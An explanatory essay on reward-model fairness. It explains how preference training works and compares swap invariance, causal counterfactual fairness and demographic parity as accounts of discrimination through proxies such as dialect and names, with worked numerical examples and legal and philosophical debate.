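# Does enforcing invariance to protected attributes leave reward models discriminating through proxies?

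## Reward models, protected attributes and proxies

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a single score for how much people would prefer it. Chatbot developers use these scores late in training to push a language model towards answers people like, and sometimes after training to pick the best of several candidate answers. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce responses that score highly, so a reward model whose scores shift with a person's race or sex can change how a chatbot treats people who never see the scores.

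One proposed safeguard is to make a reward model's score invariant to protected attributes, so that replacing "a Black patient" with "a white patient" should not change it. But a name, dialect or neighbourhood can suggest a person's race without stating it, and replacing the explicit word leaves these proxies in place. How much this matters depends partly on how the scores are produced and partly on what counts as discrimination.

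### Fitting scores to preferences

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which labellers see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the usual method, in which developers take a language model that already follows instructions, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the preferred responses tend to score higher than the others.

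The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ under prompt $x$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ under prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then choose the network's parameters to minimise the loss

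$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum when the preferred response leads by two points, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by two.

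Only a difference between two scores under the same prompt appears in this loss. Take any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score under that prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Every pair contributes exactly what it did before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only in this way, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. The ambiguity is older than language models. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, notes that the data cannot identify the underlying values without an extra constraint. Developers sometimes add one, such as setting the average score under every prompt to zero, but this is a convention that isn't based on labellers' judgements.

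The constant complicates fairness. Suppose a reward model scores two answers 3 and 1 when the prompt describes a Black patient, and scores the same two answers 13 and 11 when the patient is white. The loss is the same as for a model that gives 3 and 1 both times, so the ten-point gap between the prompts may not reflect any preference that labellers expressed. Such a gap would still matter a great deal if an employer described each job applicant in a separate prompt and ranked the applicants by raw score, because the ranking would depend on constants that the comparisons did not determine.

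### From scores to a policy

In the reinforcement-learning stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training began, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective, as Rafailov and colleagues show, gives each response the probability

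$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies the exponential term and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so it drops out here too. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, goes further and holds that any two reward models with the same rankings will train the same policy. That is true when the developer simply keeps the top-scoring candidate. It is too strong for the objective above: doubling every score difference leaves the rankings alone and still moves the policy further from its starting point.

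A common training method removes the constant by construction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 later applied at larger scale, samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in the original experiments) and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

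$G$ is the size of the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, which are those that score above the group's average, and lowers the probability of the rest. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO doesn't need that network because it takes the baseline from the group. In the patient example, rewards of 3 and 1 become advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 13 and 11.

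A reward model's reactions to group membership can still affect the policy. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt, kept those with no demographic word to swap, and scored each one twice, under a prompt that names one group and under a copy that names the other. Skywork, the reward model in their experiments, scored identical text about 0.24 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, and higher by about as much under the male prompt than under the female one. GRPO cancels that shift. But responses also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not cancel this difference, because it changes which response to a given prompt scores best. If warm answers score best when the prompt names one group, and blunt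 lists score best when it names another, the policy will learn to write differently to the two groups.

### Four ways in for group membership

The prompt in these experiments names a group explicitly, which is only one way race or sex can affect a score.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, uses the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user who writes the prompt. In its example, Mary and John send the same query, and the chatbot advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The name need not be in the message, since some chatbots store it from earlier conversations. The user's writing style can also indicate which groups they belong to.

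The prompt may instead describe someone other than the user. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote prompts for 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether a firm should offer a job to "a 30-year-old white female accountant". A single conversation can also name both the user and another person. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily. An audit that varied only Emily's name would miss any effect of Lakisha's.

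A third route is the style of the response. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared reward model scores for texts in mainstream American English with scores for versions in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Unlike in the two routes above, the cue varies between responses to the same prompt. The comparisons used in the loss determine the score difference between such responses, so per-prompt standardisation will not remove it. A response can also state the attribute. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical responses and checked whether the preference changed. They acknowledge that few real responses open like that, but the test isolates the effect of the words.

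The annotators' influence is the hardest to detect, because it leaves no word in the text that could be swapped. If annotators from one group find a joke sexist and those from another do not, the make-up of the workforce decides whether the response with the joke wins. There is some evidence of such differences. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of a "sexist" label on a tweet were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white ones, and less than half as high for Latino annotators. However, the tweet's wording affected the label far more than the annotator's demographics did, and labelling a tweet is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers.

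Few datasets link preference ratings to information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which researchers still rely on, links ratings of chatbot responses to detailed profiles of the 1,500 people who gave them. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes these participants as spread over 75 countries and counts the dataset among the few with the features needed to study individual preferences. Mire and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about who annotated most reward datasets. Elle compared the scores that seven open reward models give to survey answers with the answers of American respondents, and found that the models agreed best with people from the South with less formal education. This result does not establish who the annotators were, because a reward model's scores also reflect the earlier training of the language model it is built on.

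### Attributes, proxies and cues

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law limits as a reason for treating people differently. Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, covers race, sex, color, religion and national origin (National Women's Law Center, *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer*, 2026). A separate statute covers age.

A proxy is a feature that is not a protected attribute but carries information about one. Names are the classic example. In an experiment that Eloundou and colleagues recount, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications that did not state the applicant's race. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Dialects and postcodes are also proxies. All of these are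 imperfect, since many people have a name, an accent or an address that would mislead a stranger. Most proxies also carry other information. A postcode is correlated with race in many cities, but it also determines how far a person lives from the office. This causes much of the difficulty with proxies, because a rule that removes the information about the protected attribute tends to remove some of the other information too.

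In text, a protected attribute can be stated by an explicit cue ("a Black woman") or suggested by an implicit one, such as a name or dialect, which acts as a proxy. Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with both kinds of cue. One set of prompts stated age, race and gender, and the other gave the age and a name that Americans associate with a particular race and gender. The model favoured women and non-white people in both sets, but less when race and gender were suggested only by the name. These were decisions by a policy, not scores from a reward model, but they show that a system can respond to the two kinds of cue to different degrees, so a test that uses only one kind may misjudge the response to the other.

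### Two legal theories and the question they raise

US law has two theories of discrimination, which apply differently to proxies. The disparate-treatment theory forbids treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains that this theory concerns intentional harm, so an employer who rejects an applicant because she is a woman has broken the rule, whatever the effect on women in general.

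Disparate impact law prohibits neutral practices that disproportionately burden a group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer must show a real need for the height requirement, and can still lose if step stools would work as well. The scope of disparate impact is now disputed, since the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) would limit it to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

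A reward model that gives the same score when "Black" is changed to "white" satisfies something close to the ban on disparate treatment. Demir and colleagues train with word-swapping rules that exchange "he" with "she" and "black" with "white" but leave names and implicit cues unchanged. The model may still score a response lower for its dialect, or favour different advice for Lakisha than for Emily. "Invariant" can mean that the score stays the same when words are swapped, when everything that group membership causes is changed, or when whole groups are compared. People who agree on the experimental results may therefore still disagree on whether the model has failed, because they disagree on which kind of invariance fairness requires.

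One answer is to forbid only the attribute itself, so that the score may not depend on race or sex but may depend on anything else, however closely it tracks them. Another is to require scores to come out alike across groups, whichever features produced them. A third is to judge each proxy by whether its use is justified. By that standard, a reward model might fairly mark down African American Language in a cover letter when the user has asked for formal mainstream English. It would not be justified for the dialect of "What my partner iPhone PIN?", a test prompt from Mire and colleagues, to determine whether a refusal scores higher than an answer that gives the PIN.

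## What "invariant to an attribute" can mean

Take an employer who uses a reward model to rank application letters. All the letters respond to one prompt, so the arbitrary constant that a prompt can add to its scores does not affect the ranking. Suppose the score of a letter works out as

$$r = 2q - g - 1.5d$$

where $q$ is the letter's quality, $g$ is 1 if the letter names the applicant as a member of group B and 0 if it names group A, and $d$ is 1 if the letter is in dialect. The groups are equal in size and write equally good letters. Dialect appears in 60% of B's letters and 10% of A's, and has nothing to do with quality. On average, A's letters outscore B's by

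$$1 + 1.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 1.75$$

The word that names the group accounts for 1 point of this 1.75-point gap, and dialect accounts for the other 0.75. A developer who promises to make the score invariant to group membership could mean removing the 1 point, the whole 1.75, or an amount that depends on why the two groups write differently.

### Exchanging the words

Swap invariance is the narrowest of these promises. The score must stay the same when only the words naming the attribute change. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, worked this out for classifiers that flag toxic comments. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of copies of a text $x$ that one can make by exchanging one identity word for another. A classifier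 $f$ passes, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

For a reward model, $f$ is the score $r$. If the exchanged word is in the prompt, applying the requirement to the difference between two responses' scores makes more sense, because preference training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt.

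Some swaps ought to change the output, so someone has to decide which ones count before running the test. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and Garg and colleagues warn that forcing equal scores on such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group. They therefore concentrated on comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic, where they expected fewer such pairs. Demir and colleagues label each of about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail affects what a correct response must contain, and train for invariance only where it does not.

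In the letters example, swap invariance means a zero weight on $g$. If the developer deletes that term, the score becomes $2q - 1.5d$ and the gap falls to 0.75. But developers can rarely edit a reward model's formula directly. They retrain the model instead, on labels that still contain the penalty on group B.

Suppose the developer refits the score by least squares, using the old scores as labels and leaving $g$ out. Dialect now has to stand in for the missing variable. The textbook formula for omitted-variable bias gives the new weight on $d$ as the old one plus the weight on $g$ times $\delta$, the slope from a regression of $g$ on $d$:

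$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = \frac{0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.35}{0.35 \times 0.65} = \frac{0.125}{0.2275} \approx 0.55$$

The 0.30 is the share of all letters that are both from group B and in dialect, and 0.35 is the share in dialect. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. About 86% of dialect letters come from group B, against 31% of the rest, and the difference between those shares is 0.55. The new weight on dialect is therefore

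$$-1.5 + (-1) \times 0.55 \approx -2.05$$

and the gap is $2.05 \times 0.5 \approx 1.02$. Quality keeps its weight of 2 because it is unrelated to both other variables. A reward model fits pairwise choices with a logistic loss, so its figures would differ somewhat, but here the weight on dialect would still grow.

Garg and colleagues tried three remedies. One replaces every identity word with a generic marker, another adds swapped copies of the training texts with their original labels, and the third penalises any difference between the outputs for a text and its swapped copy. In this linear example all three would give −2.05 (the third if the penalty is strong enough), because each stops the model from using $g$ but leaves the labels unchanged. Garg and colleagues warn that, under the first method, a model without access to the identity word may still discriminate through signals associated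 with it. The retrained score passes the swap test perfectly, yet it penalises dialect more heavily than the original did.

### Changing what group membership causes

Causal counterfactual fairness asks about a different person, where swap invariance asks about a different text. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a prediction about someone stay the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. Their definition needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how a protected attribute $A$ and unobserved background factors $U$ produce a person's other characteristics $X$. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is fair if, for every $x$, $a$, $a'$ and $y$,

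$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means the attribute is set to $a'$. To calculate the right-hand side, one infers the background factors from what is known about the person, sets the attribute to $a'$, and runs the equations forward again. Anything downstream of the attribute can change.

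If an applicant from group B writes in dialect, a swap changes the group named in the letter but leaves the dialect. The causal calculation may change the dialect too, if growing up in group B is why the applicant writes that way. The score $2q - 1.5d$ then changes, so it fails the causal test. A score of $2q$ passes as long as group membership does not affect quality. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is fair in this sense if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly.

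It is tempting to see this as swap invariance with stricter demands, but a predictor can satisfy the causal requirement and fail the swap test. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. In the simplest version,

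$$X = A + U, \qquad Y = U$$

where $X$ is the preference for red cars, $A$ is race, $U$ is aggression and $Y$ is accidents. An insurer who predicts from the car alone will overcharge people of that race. An insurer who uses both car and race will arrive at $X - A$, which is exactly $U$, and the prediction is counterfactually fair. But if someone edits the race on the form and leaves the car alone, the prediction changes. The insurer has to look at race to undo its effect on the car, which is precisely what the swap test penalises.

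Kusner and colleagues also tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance scores and earlier grades. A predictor that left out race and sex still changed its predictions when they simulated the same students with a different race, though less than a predictor that used all the variables. It looked fair with respect to sex only because sex had little effect on entrance scores and earlier grades. The simulation assumed that their own causal model of law students was correct. The two counterfactually fair versions were modestly less accurate, with typical prediction errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 without race and sex and 0.873 with all the variables.

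### Comparing whole groups

Statistical independence, or demographic parity, needs no causal model. The scores must have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(r \le t \mid A = a) = P(r \le t \mid A = a') \quad \text{for every threshold } t$$

In the letters example, this requires a zero weight on dialect. Adding a bonus for group B to offset the dialect penalty, as in $2q + 0.75g - 1.5d$, gives the groups equal averages but not equal distributions. B's letters are split 60/40 between dialect and mainstream English and A's are split 10/90, so the dialect penalty spreads B's scores out more. The distributions match only when both $g$ and $d$ have zero weight. The bonus also fails the swap test, because naming group B raises the score.

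Independence is a property of groups, so it doesn't protect any particular individual. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) recounts an earlier criticism that a developer can achieve independence by reclassifying some members of a group regardless of their characteristics. For example, an employer could satisfy it by promoting random applicants from group B until the groups' selection rates matched.

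### When quality differs too

The example has been an easy case because, with equal quality in both groups, $2q$ satisfies all three requirements. Suppose instead that A's letters are better by 0.2 on average. Quality has a weight of 2, so this adds 0.4 to every gap.

| Score | Gap with equal quality | Gap when A's quality is 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| $2q - g - 1.5d$ (original) | 1.75 | 2.15 |
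| $2q - 2.05d$ (refitted without $g$) | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| $2q - 1.5d$ ($g$ deleted) | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| $2q$ | 0 | 0.40 |

The refitted row keeps the earlier weights. A fresh fit would also raise the weight on quality a little, because quality is now itself a weak proxy for group membership.

Swap invariance permits the extra 0.4 because no identity word produces it, but independence requires removing it, whatever its cause. The developer could add 0.4 to the score of every letter from group B, which violates swap invariance, or could stop using quality. The developer could also use the score $2q + 0.8d$, which gives the two groups equal averages by rewarding dialect just enough to offset the difference in quality. The full distributions would still differ, but a training penalty based only on averages would allow this score.

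Under causal counterfactual fairness, whether the 0.4 difference is allowed depends on what caused it. If B's applicants write weaker letters because their group was sent to worse schools, group membership causes the difference and it must be removed. If the employer happened to advertise where experienced members of A and inexperienced members of B would see the job, the difference can remain, because belonging to B did not make any individual's letter worse. The letters and scores could be identical in both cases, so we cannot determine which one applies by auditing the reward model alone.

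### A condition that data can test

Nobody gets to read the letter an applicant would have written as a member of another group, so nobody can check causal counterfactual fairness directly. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, looked for a consequence of it that ordinary data can test. They write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed had some attribute $Z$ taken the value $z$, and call a predictor counterfactually invariant if

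$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

When $Z$ is a protected attribute, this is causal counterfactual fairness. Such a predictor can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect. A causal diagram shows what that part must be independent of, which depends on how the text $X$ and the label $Y$ came about.

Sometimes the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. If $Z$ and the label are associated only because of a common cause, or because $Z$ changes parts of the text that readers respond to, an invariant predictor must be statistically independent of $Z$, written $f(X) \perp Z$. If the association instead comes from how the data were selected, and the parts of the text that $Z$ affects add no further information about the label, the condition is $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. The scores must then have the same distribution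 across groups among texts with the same label, a form of conditional parity called equalised odds. The same condition holds when the label causes the text, as when a critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it.

Preference labels are like the helpfulness votes, since annotators read the responses before they choose. Wang and colleagues present their causal reward model as counterfactually invariant, but they train it by penalising differences in distribution. They acknowledge that removing those differences is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. According to Demir and colleagues, Choi and colleagues (2026) retrain reward models under parity, equalised-odds or counterfactual-fairness constraints. With any such method, it is worth checking which condition the training actually enforces.

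Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model more sensitive to the attribute. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, BERT, to predict star ratings from Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they flipped a coin for each review and marked the result in its most common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" after one outcome. After training, they reversed the marks and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The conditional penalty, which fits data where the label causes the text, reduced the rate to 1.4%. The lowest rate with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In a similar test on real differences in sentiment, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

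Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it concerns distributions rather than individuals. Kusner and colleagues had already made a similar point about average effects, which can be zero when half the people are strongly discriminated against and the other half are strongly favoured. Veitch and colleagues add that the attribute may still influence a predictor that satisfies the condition, for example if the causal diagram omits a common cause of the attribute and the text.

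The condition can also be too strict. The theorem assumes that the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect is also statistically independent of $Z$, which Veitch and colleagues call the main limitation of their paper. The assumption fails in the advertising version of the letters example, where quality differs between the groups but group membership does not cause the difference. A score of $2q$ is counterfactually fair there, but a penalty for dependence would still push the developer to remove the 0.4.

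### Does the causal requirement reduce to parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the causal apparatus adds very little to demographic parity. Half of their argument assumes that the background factors $U$ are independent of the protected attribute. If a person's prediction would be the same whatever their group, then only $U$ can affect the distribution of predictions. Since $U$ has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions.

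The other half is more surprising. Given any score that satisfies parity, we can define the latent factor $U$ to be the score itself and have the new predictor output $U$. This predictor ignores the attribute once $U$ is fixed, so it meets the definition. Rosenblatt and Witter know that this construction fails if the causal model comes first. Their theorem covers the case where someone has only the score and may build a causal model to go with it.

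Ricardo Silva, one of the four authors of the original definition, thinks this freedom gives the game away. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that a quantity does not become a cause of people's characteristics because a proof calls it $U$. Silva's counterexample scores each person by their standing within their own group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

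where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of $X$ in the person's group. If $X$ follows a bell curve in both groups, the scores have the same distribution in both, so parity holds. Would an applicant's score have been the same in the other group? That depends on the correlation between the value of $X$ they would have in one group and the value they would have in the other. With a correlation of 1, they keep their place. With a correlation of zero, somebody near the top of group A could have landed anywhere in group B. No dataset contains both values for the same person, so the data cannot settle the correlation.

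The same thing happens with dialect in the letters example. If everyone who would write in dialect as a member of A would also do so as a member of B, then five in six of B's dialect writers would have used mainstream English as members of A. It could also be that none of B's dialect writers would have used dialect as members of A, while a quarter of B's mainstream writers would have. Both possibilities fit the 60% and 10% exactly. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) gives a related example in which two causal diagrams generate the same data but lead to different verdicts on fairness.

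Researchers who want to calculate counterfactuals have to rule out some of these stories by assumption. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a programme that decides each week whether a patient taking opioids gets an automated call or a live counsellor. They argue that omitting ethnicity would not be enough, because Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons, and the programme could underestimate their pain. They instead estimate what each patient would have reported as a member of another group, assuming that the patient would keep the same rank among comparable patients in that group. This may be plausible for pain scores, but data about real patients cannot confirm it.

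Silva also rejects the claim that counterfactual fairness always implies parity. A counterfactually fair predictor may use characteristics that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, as in the advertising example, and it then violates parity. Anthis and Veitch show how the relationship depends on context. They assume that the attribute affects neither the label nor the parts of the text that matter for it, so any association between attribute and label is spurious. Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. A predictor of crime is then counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies parity. If the association instead comes from how people entered the dataset, the equivalent condition is equalised odds or calibration (among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in every group). In an experiment on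 income data with an artificial protected attribute, their counterfactually fair predictor had a parity gap of almost zero in the first setting, and gaps of 0.13 and 0.14 in the other two settings.

This is compatible with Silva, who shows that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness even in very simple settings. Anthis and Veitch assume "faithfulness", which means that no two causal effects cancel exactly, and Silva's score relies on such a cancellation. An exact cancellation would be very unlikely in data that nobody has tampered with. Faithfulness may be a less reasonable assumption for a reward model trained with a penalty for dependence, because the penalty favors such cancellations. The score $2q + 0.8d$, with its bonus for dialect, is a simple example.

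The equivalence is therefore false in general, but part of it holds when the background factors are independent of the attribute, which rules out both common causes and selective entry into the dataset. In that case, a predictor that fails parity cannot be counterfactually fair, so a simple statistical test can expose a failure. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a case from the 1970s, in which the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. The difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and it vanished within departments. The proof also shows that if sex influences which department people apply to, a university can fail counterfactual fairness even when it treats men and women identically within every department.

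### Can race be switched on its own?

The causal requirement assumes that we can change a person's group and work out what follows. Anthis and Veitch use Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, to illustrate the difficulty. They ask, without trying to answer, whether the white Bob is someone born to white parents or someone whose parents were themselves born to white parents, and whether he would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood.

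The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that modeling discrimination as the "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people is wrong, not just ambiguous. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, trace the error to an assumption called modularity, which holds that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. A diagram of the Berkeley case has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. They argue that drawing this diagram assumes sex is a trait that exists on its own and then produces social patterns outside itself.

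Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many of these supposed effects are part of what the category is. In their analogy, a diagram might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity would then let us replace Mass with a Saturday service at a temple for all Catholics without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if nobody attended it, and the Pope and the sacraments were also replaced, Catholicism would no longer exist and so could not have effects. They make the same argument about sex and the choice of a mathematics department, which carries social meanings about men and women.

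If they are right, the letters example has a flaw that no calculation can fix, because the formula weights group membership and dialect as though they were separate things. If speaking a dialect is part of what it means to belong to group B, then marking it down already treats the group worse, and the 0.75 is not an indirect effect.

Defenders of causal methods have several replies. Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible although nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters make one of these changes when they randomise the names on job applications, which alters the employer's perception of race. Silva accepts that composite categories are difficult to handle but denies that this rules out every meaningful aspect of race as a cause. Abandoning the idea that race can be a cause would also call into question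 such experiments, which researchers widely regard as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal notion in algorithmic fairness criteria and in US law.

Specialists in causal inference now predominantly appeal to perception, and they commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question this equivalence because, if it held, studies of perception could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

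Garg and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by changing words in a text without claiming to change anybody's race. This works well for reward models, which receive only text. Exchanging "Black" for "white" in a letter is well defined, and if the score changes, the model is responding to the word. But the edited letter may still be in African American Language and describe a life in a majority-Black neighbourhood, so an unchanged score tells us little about how the model treats Black applicants.

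The objection therefore weakens causal counterfactual fairness most, because that criterion depends on saying what else would have changed if the attribute had been different. It doesn't apply to independence, because comparing two groups requires only deciding who belongs to each. But Kohler-Hausmann would not accept a purely statistical test either. On her account, "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, so applying the word requires an account of the social practices that make up the category and a moral view of what is fair in that setting. To judge a penalty on dialect, one would have to ask what the dialect signifies to the people reading the letter and whether the job gives the employer any good reason to care about it.

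## The case for forbidding only the attribute itself

Some people think that a reward model must not score a response differently because a text says "Black" or "woman", and that anything else that affects the score is a matter of quality, not discrimination. Legal scholars call the broader principle anticlassification, because it objects to sorting people by race or sex. *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) contrasts it with antisubordination, which objects to practices that keep a group in an inferior position. Segregated schools violated both principles, but affirmative action violates only anticlassification, because it sorts people by race to improve a group's position.

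### Reasons to stop at the attribute

The moral argument is that each person is owed a judgement that does not depend on group membership. Its best-known slogan is Chief Justice John Roberts's statement that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race, written in 2007 when the US Supreme Court struck down school assignment plans in Seattle and Louisville. Some computer scientists define fairness similarly. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the absence of disparate treatment, meaning that a model's behaviour should not vary with someone's demographic identity when that identity is irrelevant to the interaction. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a sensitive attribute should not influence a reward model's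 decisions, while an "unrestricted" attribute may do so in context. However, two of its three training constraints compare whole groups, which goes well beyond this premise.

Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, complains that the Supreme Court has said almost nothing about what treating someone "as an individual" means. Eidelson's own account rests on respect for a person's autonomy, which means an inference from race need not be disrespectful. The social meaning of racial classification might still justify colour-blind rules, but Eidelson finds no more basic moral wrong behind them and concludes that judges who enforce them should do so with regret. Shin (2016), another legal scholar, argues that rules about individual treatment limit how a society may pursue equality between groups, but do not make groups irrelevant.

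These criticisms matter most when someone uses race for a purpose, such as integrating a school. They are much weaker against a ban on arbitrary score changes in a reward model. If an answer about cooking rice scores lower when "Black" replaces "white" in the prompt, the drop serves no purpose anyone would defend.

A second argument is that this rule is easy to test. To run the test that Garg and colleagues devised, a developer needs a text, a list of words to swap and a tolerance. One failing pair shows a violation, though the developer needs many passing pairs to show that violations are rare. The developer doesn't need to know the race of the people who wrote the texts. Wang, Phan and colleagues oppose this approach in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) and attribute much of its popularity to this convenience. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about individual cases in *Bostock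 v. Clayton County* (2020), asking whether an employer would have made a different choice if the employee's sex had been different.

The standard also avoids a dispute about which correlates of race or sex may affect a decision. Names, dialects, hobbies and postcodes all carry some information about groups, and reasonable people disagree about which are acceptable. The list of protected attributes is short, and legislators have already written it. Justice Lewis Powell made a related argument in *Bakke*, a 1978 case on university admissions, when he wrote that judges are not competent to do the sociological and political analysis needed to rank groups by how much protection they deserve. Wang and colleagues criticise the standard for avoiding the dispute, because this lets researchers ignore historical discrimination. Its defenders value it because two developers with opposed politics can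 run the same test and agree on the result.

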